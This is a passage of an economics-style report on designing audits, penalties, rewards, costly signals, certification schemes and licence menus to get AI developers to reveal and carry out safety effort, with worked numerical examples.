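The standard advice, which Kaplow and Shavell take from the economist Gary Becker, is to set the penalty as high as the offender's wealth allows and save money by auditing less often. With a penalty of 1,960, a 1-in-40 chance of an audit would be enough. A diligent developer's expected loss from false alarms would still be 2.5, but it would now come from a 1-in-800 chance of losing 2,000. A company that could not survive such a loss might stay off the favourable track even if it was diligent. Kaplow and Shavell accept that lower penalties may be better when audits can be wrong and people dislike risk.

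### Rewarding developers that pass

A regulator can also reward a developer that passes an audit. Kaplow and Shavell note that rewards for honesty could improve enforcement further, although authorities do not usually pay them. They cite work on random audits by Mookherjee and Png (1989), who set no ceiling on such rewards and relied on people's dislike of risk to keep the rewards moderate.

Rewarding developers for passing an audit could help a great deal when limited liability keeps penalties low. Suppose the penalty is capped at 40, but the regulator gives nothing for joining the favourable track and 160 for passing an audit. With one audit in four, a diligent developer expects 0.25 × (0.95 × 160 − 0.05 × 40) − 20 = 17.5, and a shirking one expects 0.25 × (0.2 × 160 − 0.8 × 40) = 0. These are the same results as with a penalty of 160, and the regulator can audit one developer in four instead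 of five in eight. A shirking developer now risks missing the reward as well as paying the penalty, and it doesn't need any assets of its own to miss a reward.

The drawback is that three in four diligent developers would spend 20 on safety that year and receive nothing. A large company might tolerate this if it expected to be on the track for many years, but a small one might not. It is also hard to quadruple rewards such as faster approvals and give them to only a quarter of the developers.

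### When the regulator can only withhold payment

*Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (Fallah and Jordan, 2023) studies a regulator that cannot fine firms but pays them for their work and can withhold payment. Each firm decides whether to spend c on safety, and a firm that does not causes visible harm with probability h. The regulator inspects with probability p. An inspection shows without error whether the firm spent c, but gives no information about the rest of its work.

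A firm that neglects safety keeps its payment only if it escapes both inspection and visible harm, which has a probability of (1 − p)(1 − h). To make safety worthwhile, the payment must therefore be at least

c / [1 − (1 − p)(1 − h)].

If c is 20 and h is 0.02, the payment has to be 1,000 without inspections. Inspecting one firm in ten reduces it to about 170, and one in four to about 75. The first few inspections save the most money because without them the firm has almost nothing to fear.

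Fallah and Jordan prove that when harm is rare, contracts that pay the firm a share of the value it produces can fail to make it careful. If the whole value multiplied by h is less than the cost of safety, no such contract will work without inspections. In the example, where h is 0.02, the firm would have to produce at least 1,000 of value to justify spending 20 on safety. For catastrophes, h could be far smaller, which would raise that threshold.

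However, this contract would not separate developers. A careless developer with a cost of 60 would gain only 15 from a payment of 75 if it did the safety work, but would expect about 55 if it joined and skipped the work. Because there is no fine, it can lose only the payment. This agrees with the audit condition, since if F is zero, even a perfect audit has to be certain to happen before shirking stops being profitable. Fallah and Jordan's contract gets a firm with a known cost to make an effort, but a menu also has to keep out firms that would never do so.

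In their model, the regulator also inspects less often and pays firms more when inspections become more expensive. For example, suppose the regulator minimises the payment plus the expected cost of inspection, with c and h as before. If an inspection costs 100, the regulator should inspect 43% of the time and pay about 45. If an inspection costs 400, it should inspect 21% of the time and pay about 90. When safety becomes more expensive, the payment also rises, but inspections can become more or less frequent, because a firm with a larger payment has more to lose.

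### Sharing out a few auditors

A regulator with a fixed number of inspectors may do best to treat similar firms differently. Fallah and Jordan give an example in which concentrating extra inspections on one of two identical firms is worth more than dividing them equally. They then suppose that half the firms cost more to inspect but are otherwise identical. Once there are enough firms, the regulator never inspects the expensive half and relies on higher payments to keep those firms careful.

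Fallah and Jordan point out that this gives firms a reason to make themselves hard to inspect, since they could escape inspection and also receive more money. An AI developer might do this by keeping poor records or spreading its safety work across many teams. But the result assumes that payment alone can make every firm careful, which is false when harm is rare enough. A regulator worried about catastrophes could not leave half of the developers uninspected, and there may be too few developers for the result to apply.

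Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study a different way of allocating audits, in which the audit rate depends on what a person claims. Their examples include a US benefit for people with less than $2,000 in countable assets. The authority announces a rate for each claim, and people then decide whether to lie. A claim that pays more needs a higher rate to make lying unprofitable. If an AI menu had two favourable tracks with rewards of 20 and 40, and the other numbers were as in the first row of the table, the regulator would have to audit 14% of the developers on the first track and 25% on the second.

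Das and colleagues also show that, under some assumptions, the authority gains nothing by waiting to see how many people make each claim before it sets the rates. One assumption is that there are so many people that no single claim affects the totals, which isn't true with four developers on a track.

If a regulator oversaw only four developers and gave each one a separate 25% chance of an audit every year, it would audit nobody in 32% of years. It could instead pick one of the four by lot every year, which keeps each developer's chance at 25% and makes the cost predictable. It should hold the draw after the year's work is due, because if it announced the result in January, the other three would know they could reduce their safety effort until December.

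### Moving firms between strict and light groups

A regulator that deals with the same firms for years can also use their compliance records. In Harrington's (1988) model, as summarised by Fallah and Jordan, the regulator moves firms between two groups according to how they behave, and one group faces more frequent inspections and higher fines. A firm that breaks the rules therefore risks stricter treatment in later years as well as a fine now.

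For a diligent developer tempted to slack for a year, the threat of removal from the favourable track can replace many audits. Suppose the penalty is capped at 40 and the regulator audits one developer in five. The diligent developer expects 19.2 a year if it does the work and 27.2 if it doesn't, so it gains 8 by slacking. Slacking also raises its chance of failing an audit by 15 percentage points. If failure means losing at least three further years on the track, worth 57.6 in total, the extra risk lowers its expected payoff by 8.6. This exceeds the gain from slacking, so the developer keeps doing the work.

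The same threat of expulsion does not deter a careless developer, which never meant to do the work. It would gain 27.2 a year by cheating until an audit caught it, and expulsion would then return it to the ordinary track, where it would have been if it had never lied. To deter it, the regulator needs a strict group that is worse than the ordinary track. Four years of extra duties that cost the developer 30 a year would add 120 to the fine of 40, and one audit in four would again be enough. These duties would raise the total penalty above the cap on fines only if the developer could afford them and could not escape them by leaving the country or starting again under another name.

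A developer's record can also determine when audits happen. *Optimal auditing and insurance in a dynamic model of tax compliance* considers taxpayers who begin with low incomes and may later move to high ones, which they could hide. The best policy starts random audits only after a taxpayer has reported low income for long enough. An AI regulator might similarly leave a developer alone for a while after a thorough audit, since its costs are unlikely to have changed much. But income in this model changes by chance, while a developer chooses its safety effort. If it knew it would not be audited for a year, it could stop its safety work as soon as the auditors left.

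### Lower penalties for developers that confess

Audits can also cost less if developers report their own failures. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, people who confess to a harmful act pay a fixed penalty, and the authority examines only those who do not confess. The authority sets this penalty at or slightly below what a guilty person would expect to lose by keeping quiet, so people have the same reason as before to avoid the harmful act.

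On the favourable track, a developer that shirks and keeps quiet expects to lose pd(R + F). At the lowest audit rate that deters shirking, this equals R, so a developer that confesses should give back its reward and pay no fine. In the first row of the table, it returns 40 instead of facing a one-in-five chance of losing 200.

Choosing from a menu is a form of self-reporting. A careless developer that chooses the ordinary track admits that it will not meet the higher standard, and gives up the reward at the start instead of returning it later. Kaplow and Shavell extend their model to several acts of different severity and find that the authority should most often examine people who claim to have done no harm. It need not examine those who admit to the worst acts, because they already pay the highest penalty. Townsend's investor and the AI regulator concentrate their audits on favourable claims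 for the same reason.

Early confession may be worth more than the saving on audits. Kaplow and Shavell mention that prompt reports of a toxic spill can help people limit the damage, and the same could apply to a stolen model or a failed safeguard. But they also explain why people do not confess in practice. The discount is often too small, some offenders do not know they have broken a rule, and others know the authority is unlikely to find out. A developer that expects an audit to find its particular failure only 40% of the time would lose 20 on average by keeping quiet, so it would not return 40. A regulator could accept 20 from everyone who confesses, but shirking would then be profitable for developers that are easier to catch.

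The people in a company who know about a failure may not be the ones who decide whether to report it. Angelucci and Han study corporate crimes in which employees can come forward with evidence before an accident. They find that the authorities should reduce, but not eliminate, the company's penalty when its employees report the misconduct. The reduction encourages employers that tolerate the misconduct to let their staff report it. OpenAI's former exit agreements gave its staff an incentive not to report.

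### Whether the regulator will carry out the audits

All of these schemes assume that the regulator will do what it announced. But if the menu works, every developer on the favourable track is diligent. An audit then costs money and can produce only a clean result or a false alarm, so the regulator would rather cancel it. Careless developers can foresee this and will join the favourable track too. Khalil (1997) examined this problem of a regulator that cannot commit to audits in advance.

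A regulator that decides each year whether audits are worthwhile will audit only if enough developers are shirking. Suppose an audit costs 40 and the regulator recovers 200 by catching a shirking developer, but gains nothing from condemning a diligent one. With a detection rate of 0.8, an audit is worth its cost only if at least 25% of the developers on the favourable track are shirking. If there are equal numbers of diligent and careless developers, this happens when a third of the careless ones have joined. The regulator still audits one developer in four, because with fewer audits more careless developers would join. Being on the favourable track remains some evidence of diligence, although a quarter of the developers on it are shirking.

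More expensive audits make this worse. If an audit cost 80, it would be worthwhile only if half the developers on the track were shirking, meaning every careless developer had joined. The regulator would not audit at all if the cost were any higher. A regulator that can commit to audits in advance avoids this by paying for audits that look wasteful to deter cheats.

The loss from a lack of commitment is partly an empirical question. Di Porto has used Italian audit records to compare existing tax enforcement with a simulated policy that the authorities commit to in advance. The method does not need randomly chosen audits, which makes it practical for a tax office. But an AI regulator would have only a few audits a year to learn from.

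One response to the problem is to give the decision to someone else. *Delegation as Commitment* (Mookherjee 1989) considers a government that cannot commit to an audit policy but can hire a manager to run tax audits. The government does as well as it would with full commitment if it rewards the manager through a simple scheme based only on publicly observable totals. It cannot do as well by keeping control and making promises about the same totals. A legislature could similarly create an AI audit office and reward it for completing a set number of audits. It should not reward the office for the number of developers it condemns, because false alarms would count as successes.

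A legislature could also require a fixed number of audits and choose the developers by public lottery, so that everyone would notice a missing audit. Charging developers on the favourable track for their audits would remove the temptation to skip audits to save money. In the example, an audit that costs 40 and happens once in four years would cost a diligent developer 10 a year on average. That would reduce its expected gain from 17.5 to 7.5, and it would still join. Audits may also be useful beyond deterring lies, since an auditor could find a new danger in a diligent developer's systems.

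Committing to the penalties is harder. Kaplow and Shavell observe that if all the guilty people confess, everyone whom the authority punishes for lying is innocent. Likewise, if a menu separates developers perfectly, every developer that fails an audit on the favourable track is diligent. A regulator that understands this will want to forgive them, but if it does, careless developers will join the track. It could instead have a different team re-audit every developer that fails, and punish only those that fail both audits. If the two teams made mistakes independently, the false-alarm rate would fall from 5% to 0.25% and the detection rate from 80% to 64%. The regulator would then have to give a first audit to 31% of the developers on the track instead of 25%. That increase seems reasonable, but two teams that read the same records and interview the same staff are likely to make some of the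 same mistakes.

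## Theory of costly signals and of verification on request

A diligent developer can show its safety effort without waiting for a regulator to write a menu, either by doing something a careless developer would not copy or by asking for an audit. Economists developed the theory of both approaches in the 1970s and early 1980s, using examples from job markets and the sale of goods.

### When a signal separates

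Michael Spence (1973) considered employers who cannot see how productive a job applicant will be, but can see how long the applicant spent in education. In his example, a productive worker is worth 2 to an employer and an unproductive one is worth 1. A year of education costs the productive worker 1/2 in effort and the unproductive worker 1. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y years of education and 1 to everyone else. The productive worker will study for y years to earn the extra 1 if y is less than 2, and the unproductive worker will not if y is more than 1. Any standard between one and two years therefore separates them, even though education does not make anyone more productive in this example.

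A signal of safety effort likewise has to cost a careless developer more than the reward for seeming diligent, and cost a diligent developer less than that reward. Suppose a reputation for diligence brings a reward R of 40 (in millions of dollars, as before), which developers try to earn by delaying a finished model for extra testing. Each week of delay costs 5 in lost sales. A diligent developer recovers 3 of this, because it finds faults that would have cost more to fix after release. A careless developer would never have fixed them, so it recovers nothing. A ten-week delay therefore costs the diligent developer 20 and the careless one 50, so only the diligent one accepts it. Any delay between 8 and 20 weeks would have the same result.

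If each week cost both developers 5, they would make the same choice and wait up to 8 weeks. An equal cost can still separate rich developers from poor ones. Suppose developers can earn the reward by donating 30 to university research on AI safety. Every developer with 30 to spare will donate, whatever its type. If two of the five diligent developers have the money, and three of the five careless ones do because they saved on safety, then 40% of the donors are diligent. A regulator that trusted donors would pick diligent developers less often than one that chose at random.

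The condition can also fail when a careless developer gains more from a good reputation than a diligent one does, since the reputation might spare it restrictions that the diligent developer would hardly notice. If the reputation is worth 100 to the careless developer and 40 to the diligent one, no delay works, because it would have to be longer than 20 weeks to deter the careless developer and shorter than 20 weeks to be worthwhile for the diligent one.

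The length of the delay in this example depends on what outsiders find convincing, because nobody sets it. If they insist on fifteen weeks, a diligent developer gives up 30 to signal, when little more than 16 would have been enough. Diligent developers may even be worse off than if nobody could signal. Suppose nine developers in ten are diligent, and a regulator that can't tell them apart gives each developer nine-tenths of the reward, or 36. Once developers can signal, a diligent one that waits just over eight weeks gets about 24. It can't return to 36 by releasing its model at once, because the regulator would then think it careless. The regulator may still prefer this outcome if the extra testing makes models safer, which is a reason to encourage signals that are themselves safety work.

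### Four kinds of costly signal

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied the idea of costly signals to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). The report is largely about how governments can convince each other of their intentions, but one of its three case studies covers companies that release large language models. It divides costly signals into four kinds, mainly according to when the sender incurs the cost.

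| Kind | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | If it breaks a public commitment | A pledge to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | In the future | Continuing verification of AI systems, or accounting for the use of chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start, though its later actions can offset the cost | Investment in models whose workings are easier to interpret |

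Spence's condition depends less on when a developer pays for a signal than on whether a careless developer would pay more for it. An honest developer that makes a public commitment only has to do the work it promised, while one that intends to break the commitment loses only if it is caught. If a careless developer would lose the reward of 40 and pay a penalty F of 160 when exposed, it will make the pledge and ignore it unless the chance of exposure is at least 20%. OpenAI's pledge of computing power was a weak signal because it was hard to check.

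Sunk costs are easy for outsiders to see but may show only that a company is rich. A careless company could buy chips for a testing facility and later use them to train products, so the investment might cost it less than it would cost a diligent company that kept the chips for testing. Instalment costs are more useful if a company's priorities can change within weeks, because outsiders may notice when it stops paying.

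Reducible costs seem to match Spence's condition best. Suppose a more interpretable model costs an extra 60 to build. A diligent developer uses it to find faults early and saves 40, while a careless one hardly looks and saves only 10. Their net costs are then 20 and 50, the same as for the ten-week delay. Outsiders would still need to know enough about the technology to estimate those savings, and CSET warns that companies and governments may see a signal's costs differently. It adds that openness for the sake of signalling can conflict with privacy and security.

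### GPT-4's system card and the delayed release of Claude

CSET's case study of companies compares two decisions from the months around the launch of ChatGPT. In March 2023, OpenAI published a "system card" with GPT-4, describing the model's risks and the company's efforts to reduce them. CSET considered the document useful to researchers but less successful as a signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. Anthropic, a rival developer, held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. CSET classed the revenue Anthropic might have lost as an instalment cost and thought the delay made its safety commitments more credible. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, was on OpenAI's board at the time.

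The delay was probably the more expensive signal, but it is unclear whether it would have cost a careless company more. Any company with a finished chatbot would have lost sales by waiting, and outsiders could not see when Claude was ready or whether Anthropic had other reasons to wait. The same doubt arose in April 2026 over Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic published a 244-page system card for the model but, as University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts, had decided not to release it to the public. According to Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026), Altman called the restricted rollout "fear-based marketing". As a competitor, he has an obvious motive to make that accusation, but the restricted rollout alone does not disprove it.

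### Why developers might ask for audits

A developer that can prove how hard it works on safety does not need a wasteful signal. Sanford Grossman (1981) and Paul Milgrom (1981) showed that when proof is free, everyone but the worst has a reason to provide it. Suppose a regulator knows that three developers spend 90, 60 and 30 a year on safety, but not which is which, and treats developers better the more it thinks they spend.

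1. If nobody offers proof, the regulator assumes that each developer spends the average, 60. The first developer can do better by proving that it spends 90.
2. The two silent developers now have an average of 45. The second developer had nothing to gain from proof before, but it now proves that it spends 60.
3. Only the third developer remains, so the regulator knows that it spends 30 without auditing it.

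Economists call this process unravelling. It only requires the regulator to treat silence as a bad sign. Because it needs no fines, limited liability is no obstacle.

The cost of proof can stop the process partway. Suppose each extra unit in the regulator's estimate of a developer's spending brings that developer better treatment worth one unit, and proof costs 20. The first developer still pays for proof, but the second would gain only 15 from it, so it stays silent and the regulator can't distinguish it from the third. If proof costs 35, the outcome depends on what the regulator expects. If the regulator expects every developer to stay silent, the first would gain only 30 from proof, so it stays silent. If the regulator expects the first developer to come forward, that developer would gain 45 from proof, so it does. A regulator could encourage this outcome by announcing that it will assume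 no silent developer is among the best.

Secrecy can prevent unravelling altogether. If the first developer can't prove its spending without exposing trade secrets or security measures, average spending among silent developers stays at 60. The second developer has no reason to offer proof, even if proof is free, so the most careless developer's low spending stays hidden.

Doubt about whether silent developers have any evidence has a similar effect. If half of the ten developers at each of the three levels of spending have kept no records that an auditor could use, the silent group will contain five developers that spend 90, five that spend 60 and all ten that spend 30, even when proof is free. Their average is 52.5, so careless developers look much better than they are, and diligent ones without records look much worse. This doubt is reasonable for AI, since the essay *AI Regulation* warns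 that disclosure may require information that nobody can collect. Where developers could collect the information but don't, requiring them all to keep certain records would make their silence more revealing.

### Charging for an audit that can be wrong

A shirking developer might also ask for an audit in the hope of passing by mistake. In the earlier example, an audit caught a shirking developer 80% of the time and wrongly failed a diligent one 5% of the time. Suppose a developer receives the reward of 40 only if it asks for an audit and passes, and pays no fine if it fails. Safety work costs the diligent developer 20, so before paying for the audit it expects 0.95 × 40 − 20 = 18. A shirking developer expects 0.2 × 40 = 8. If the audit fee is between 8 and 18, only the diligent developer gains by asking. The diligent developer is much more likely to earn the reward, so willingness to pay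 the fee reflects more than wealth.

The worse audits from the same example caught 30% of shirking developers and wrongly failed 20% of diligent ones. With these audits, the diligent developer expects a payoff of 12 before the fee and the shirking one expects 28, so any fee high enough to deter the shirking developer would also deter the diligent one.

The audit cost 40 in the earlier example, which is more than a diligent developer would pay each year. The government could charge 15 and pay the other 25, or it could make each certificate last four years, so that the total reward is 160. A diligent developer that pays the full fee and does the work throughout would then expect 0.95 × 160 − 80 − 40 = 32, while one that shirks from the start would expect to lose 8.

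A careless developer could do the work for one year at a cost of 60, pass the audit and then stop. Its expected gain would be 0.95 × 160 − 60 − 40 = 52. A long-term certificate therefore needs surprise checks while it is valid, and it must be revocable.

### A tax that rises as others certify

Cicala, Hémous and Olsen (2023), in *Adverse Selection as a Policy Instrument*, design a tax that sets off unravelling among polluters. The government in their model knows an industry's total emissions and each firm's output, but not each firm's emissions. A firm can pay to certify its emissions and then pay tax on them. Otherwise it pays a tax on its output, at a rate the government bases on the average emissions of uncertified firms.

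For example, suppose three firms of equal size emit 10, 40 and 70 tons, and certification costs almost nothing. The government knows only the total of 120 tons, so it starts by charging each firm for 40. The first firm certifies its emissions. That leaves 110 tons between the other two, so the government raises their charge to 55 tons each. The second firm then certifies too, and the third is charged for the remaining 70 tons, which is what it emits, although nobody has inspected it.

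Cicala and colleagues prove that a government can reach the right level of certification in this way without knowing the distribution of emissions in advance. The proof assumes that prices are fixed and that the dirtier a firm is, the closer its emissions are to the average among firms dirtier than it. Unlike a tax on output, certification also gives a firm a reason to cut its emissions.

When certification is expensive, however, too many firms may choose it. Part of a firm's gain is a lower tax bill, which benefits the firm but not society, so the best policy charges an extra fee for certification. The same could apply to AI developers if much of their gain from an audit came from making competitors look worse.

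Cicala and colleagues apply the tax to methane leaks from oil and gas wells in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico. Leaks there vary widely from site to site, and in one random sample 15% of the sites produced 70% of the emissions. They estimate that the wells drilled in 2019 will release 2.11 million metric tons of methane over eight years and cause about $3.2 billion in harm. The table compares a tax on output with a tax on each site's emissions and excludes the cost of certification.

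| | Tax on output | Tax on emissions, approximate | Tax on emissions, exact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fall in methane (million metric tons) | 0.08 (4%) | 1.70 (about 80%) | 1.14 (54%) |
| Net benefit | $0.06 billion | $1.27 billion | $1.20 billion |

The headline result is an 80% cut, but the approximation behind it in effect allows a negative number of wells at the dirtiest sites. The exact calculation avoids this by assuming particular cost curves, and its 54% cut seems the safer figure. Both methods give almost the same net benefit, but the uncertainty is large, with a 95% range of $0.61 billion to $2.46 billion in the exact calculation.

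In the simulation, about 65% of sites certify in the first round and another 20% in the second. The first round brings little benefit because the sites that certify then hardly leak. The gains come later, as the tax on the remaining sites rises and the leakier ones certify and repair their equipment. Cicala and colleagues estimate the average benefit of full certification at about $425,000 per site. They put the cost at about $100,000, even with monthly inspections for eight years, and expect the voluntary scheme to do nearly as well as a compulsory tax on emissions.

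No government has tested this prediction on methane. The US House of Representatives passed a version of the scheme in 2021, but the final law imposed a compulsory fee based on engineering estimates of leaks. Cicala and colleagues regard this fee as essentially a tax on output. A revision of the paper (Cicala, Hemous and Olsen, 2026) still reports significant gains from the methane policy.

An AI regulator could not copy the methane tax unchanged. Remote sensors can measure the methane over an oil field, but nobody can measure the AI industry's total carelessness, so a regulator could not subtract the disclosed part from the total to find the average among silent developers. Proof is also much cheaper for a well, where a visit and audit cost about $600, than for an AI developer.

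Cicala and colleagues mention another version that does not need a known total. A regulator with few inspectors can send them only to uncertified firms, so each remaining firm is more likely to be audited as others certify. For example, if a regulator can audit two of ten developers a year, an uncertified developer faces a 20% chance of an audit at first, 33% once four others have certified, and 100% once eight have. Private auditors would have to do the certifying, because it would otherwise use up the regulator's own staff. This version seems the most useful part of the proposal for AI.

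Any scheme of this kind is weaker when firms can sell elsewhere. In a second application to Brazilian steel, Cicala and colleagues find that the best version of the policy would achieve nearly three-quarters of the benefit of a global carbon tax. But if every foreign firm may certify, the policy does slightly worse than an ordinary carbon tariff, because clean firms export while dirtier ones take over the untaxed home market.

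### Harsh default rules

A "penalty default" is a rule made deliberately unattractive to someone with private information, so that they will reveal it to escape the rule. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner introduced the term in 1989 for rules of contract law. For instance, a carrier that delivers late normally owes only the losses it could have foreseen, so a customer who would lose an unusual amount has a reason to say so beforehand. *A Penalty Default Approach to Preemptive Harm Disclosure and Mitigation* (Yew and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) proposes penalty defaults for AI systems, to get harms disclosed and reduced before they happen. Strict liability plays a similar role in the second of Fryer's two menus.

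A harsh default can replace a reward that the government cannot pay. In the fee example, passing an audit was worth 40 more than staying silent. A regulator could create the same gap by imposing duties that cost 40 on every developer that does not pass. With a fee of 15, the diligent developer would still ask for the audit and the careless one would not, but both would be 40 worse off than under the reward. The diligent developer would lose 37 on average and the careless one 40, so both would leave the country if leaving cost 35.

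The default would also apply to diligent developers that can't prove their diligence, such as new companies with few records. A provisional track might protect them. If the default were a limit on releasing new models, it would affect companies regardless of their assets, unlike strict liability.

### Who moves first, who pays and what the regulator must see

| | Menu | Costly signal | Verification on request |
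| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who moves first | The regulator, by writing the tracks | The developer | The developer, though the regulator can first announce how it will treat silence |
| Who pays | The regulator pays for rewards and usually for audits | The developer | The developer pays for some or all of the audit, and the regulator may pay for the reward |
| What must be observable | The choice of track, and the work of those the regulator audits | The signal, and roughly what it costs each type | The work of every developer that asks |

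A menu requires the most advance knowledge, because the regulator needs a fair idea of what safety work costs each type of developer before setting the terms. Verification on request requires the most auditing, since in the running example every diligent developer needs an audit each year, while the menu with a penalty of 160 needs only one audit for every four developers on the favourable track.

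At 40 per audit, audits under that menu cost the government an average of 10 a year for each developer on the track, compared with a subsidy of 25 for verification on request. If limited liability caps the penalty at 40, the government has to audit five in eight of those developers, which also costs an average of 25 each. Verification on request therefore makes most sense where regulators can't impose large fines and auditors are plentiful. Where auditors are scarce, a regulator could require one audit for entry to the demanding track and rely on random audits afterwards.

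## Mathematical models built for AI regulation

Most of the theory so far comes from work on monopolies, lenders, tax offices and polluters. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have modelled the regulation of AI developers. The model in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to a screening menu.

### Licences that pay according to test results

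In one mathematical model, a developer pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence from a menu. The regulator tests the developer's AI model from outside, without seeing how the developer built it. The developer knows how its AI model tends to perform, while the regulator sees only a limited sample of results. The licence sets how much the developer may earn given those results, so the developer bets on its own compliance when it chooses one.

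Singh and colleagues want the menu to meet two conditions:

- No non-compliant developer can expect to recover the entry fee from any licence.
- Every compliant developer can expect to earn more than the fee from at least one licence.

The simplest licence pays a fixed sum if the model passes a test and nothing if it fails. If the fee is 15 and the licence pays 250, the test may wrongly pass a non-compliant model up to 6% of the time, because at that rate the developer's expected payment is 15, which only covers the fee.

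Other licences raise or lower the developer's stake after each test result. Suppose a rule requires a model to respond safely to more than 90% of test requests. Under one licence, the stake starts as the developer's fee, and each safe response multiplies it by 1.05 while each unsafe response multiplies it by 0.55. At a true rate of 90%, the stake stays the same on average, since 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1. A developer whose model is below that rate gets back less than its fee on average, however long the test. After 100 requests, a developer whose model gave 95 safe responses has about five times its fee, while one whose model gave 85 has less than 1% of it. A more confident developer can choose a licence with larger multipliers.

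### Why a checklist can fail

Singh and colleagues prove that a menu can meet both conditions if and only if the non-compliant evidence distributions form a closed, convex set. An evidence distribution gives the probability of each possible test result for a given model. "Convex" means that any random mixture of two non-compliant models is also non-compliant, and "closed" means that the set includes its boundary, so a model exactly at the limit fails.

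A checklist of separate requirements usually violates the convexity condition. Suppose a model must refuse more than 75% of dangerous requests about biology and more than 75% of those about hacking. Model A refuses 95% of the biology requests and 65% of the hacking requests, and Model B does the reverse, so each fails one requirement. A developer that sends each request to A or B with equal probability refuses 80% of both kinds and meets both requirements.

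Under any licence that pays according to the response to one randomly chosen request, the mixture's expected payout is the average of the expected payouts for A and B. If that average exceeds the fee, the expected payout for A or B must too, and a non-compliant model gets in. A licence that keeps out both A and B therefore also keeps out the mixture, along with any single model that refuses 80% of both kinds of request, because its test results look the same as the mixture's.

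A regulator could replace the checklist with one score, such as the average of the two refusal rates. Requiring an average above 80% would exclude A and B, but also the single model that refuses 80% of both. It would admit a model that refuses every biology request and only 65% of hacking requests. Singh and colleagues also suggest prohibiting every mixture of non-compliant models, which would also exclude some compliant developers.

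The problem seems less severe in practice than the theorem implies. A regulator that sent a thousand requests of each kind could estimate the two refusal rates separately and would rarely mistake Model A's 65% for 80%. Models very close to the limit would still be hard to classify.

Singh and colleagues ran three experiments. In the first, which uses invented data, the regulator prohibits three distributions over three possible results, and a developer mixes the three models that produce them. The developer gets a licence from a regulator that tests for each distribution separately, but not from one that also prohibits mixtures.

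The second experiment uses Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which 95% of the waterbirds in the training data appear against water. An ordinarily trained model tends to rely on the background, which the regulator wants to prevent. The compliant developer used training that concentrates on the groups of pictures with the most errors. After 300 pictures to set up the test, the compliant developer's licence grew to the maximum of 250, while the other developer never recovered its fee of 15. The difference came from hard cases such as waterbirds on land. However, the regulator built its prohibited set from an ordinarily trained model and random guesses, so it knew in advance which kind of failure to look for.

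The third experiment simulates a limit on how differently a model may treat two groups of people. The test statistic overstates the difference, so some developers close to the limit may not take part, but non-compliant developers still can't expect to profit.

None of the experiments involves a large general-purpose model or a real company. The theory also assumes that everything a developer can gain depends on the licence. If a developer could earn 20 by using a non-compliant model internally or selling it abroad, it might pay the fee of 15 merely to keep its domestic customers. A test of the finished model also provides little information about effort that doesn't show in its responses, such as protecting it from theft.

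### A prize for the more compliant model

A licence of this kind gives developers little reason to do more once they are comfortably above the standard. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) adds competition by treating regulation as an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid whether it wins or not. A developer's bid is the money it spends on making its model comply, which it can't recover if the regulator rejects the model.

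The regulator rejects every model below a minimum standard and pairs the rest at random. Both developers in a pair may release their models, but the one with the more compliant model also receives a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval. Only the developer knows how much it values release and the premium.

With only a minimum standard, a developer spends just enough to meet it. With the premium, a developer that values the prize at v spends an extra

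v·F(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz,

where F(v) is the share of developers that value the prize at less than v. (F stands for the penalty elsewhere in this report.) For example, suppose every developer meets the minimum and their values for the prize are spread evenly between 0 and 50. The extra spending is then v²/100. A developer that values the prize at 40 spends an extra 16 and wins 80% of the time, for an average gain of 16. If it spent only 4, it would win 40% of the time and gain 12. If it spent 25, it would always win but gain 15. It therefore has no reason to change its bid.

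Bornstein and colleagues report that the auction raises spending on compliance by up to about 20% and participation by up to about 15%. Both figures come from calculations that assume particular distributions of developers' values. The baseline is a minimum standard with no premium, so developers can earn more in total in the auction, which would raise participation under many schemes. A fairer comparison would give the same prize money to developers that met a higher minimum standard.

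In a simulation of 100,000 pairs of developers, a developer did worse if it moved its bid away from the predicted one. This checks the mathematics, but not whether companies would behave this way. A separate experiment with image classifiers tested whether compliance costs money. As a minority group's share of the training data rose from 5% to 50%, a measure of unequal error rates between groups fell from 22.55 to 9.38. This is reasonable evidence for one kind of fairness, but it doesn't show that a regulator could measure a developer's whole safety effort on one scale.

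Bornstein and colleagues called the measured quantity "safety" in the paper's first version and "compliance" in the revised version, which seems more accurate. According to *Researchers Develop Market Approach to Greater AI Safety*, a Maryland Today article from the team's university, the scheme would still need a regulator and agreed methods of measuring safety.

The auction would also be a poor way to identify diligent developers. All developers in the model face the same cost of compliance and differ only in how much they value the rewards. The highest bidder is therefore the company that most wants the premium, which could be the company in the greatest hurry if the premium is faster approval.

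### Paying private auditors for what they find

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, study a market in which AI companies must hire private regulators, called auditors here. An auditor can invest in good methods, which catch an unsafe company 60% of the time in the main example, or save money and catch nobody. The government can't see which option the auditor chose, but the companies can see it before they decide how safely to work.

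Paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch can discourage them from investing in good methods. Suppose these methods cost an auditor 1 and the bounty is 1.2. If companies work safely whenever they face a good auditor, that auditor finds nothing and loses 1, while a poor auditor also finds nothing but breaks even. Auditors therefore stop investing, and companies return to unsafe work.

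Bova and colleagues propose a "vigilant" payment instead. Every auditor receives 1.2, but the government takes it back if the auditor missed unsafe behaviour. A good auditor whose companies work safely now earns 0.2. A poor auditor earns nothing because its companies are unsafe and it loses the payment.

A simulation included 50 auditors and 50 companies that tend to copy whichever of their peers earns more. With bounties, companies behaved much as they would have without auditors. With vigilant payments, many auditors invested, and unsafe work became less common but did not disappear. This supports the earlier argument against rewarding an audit office for each developer it condemns.

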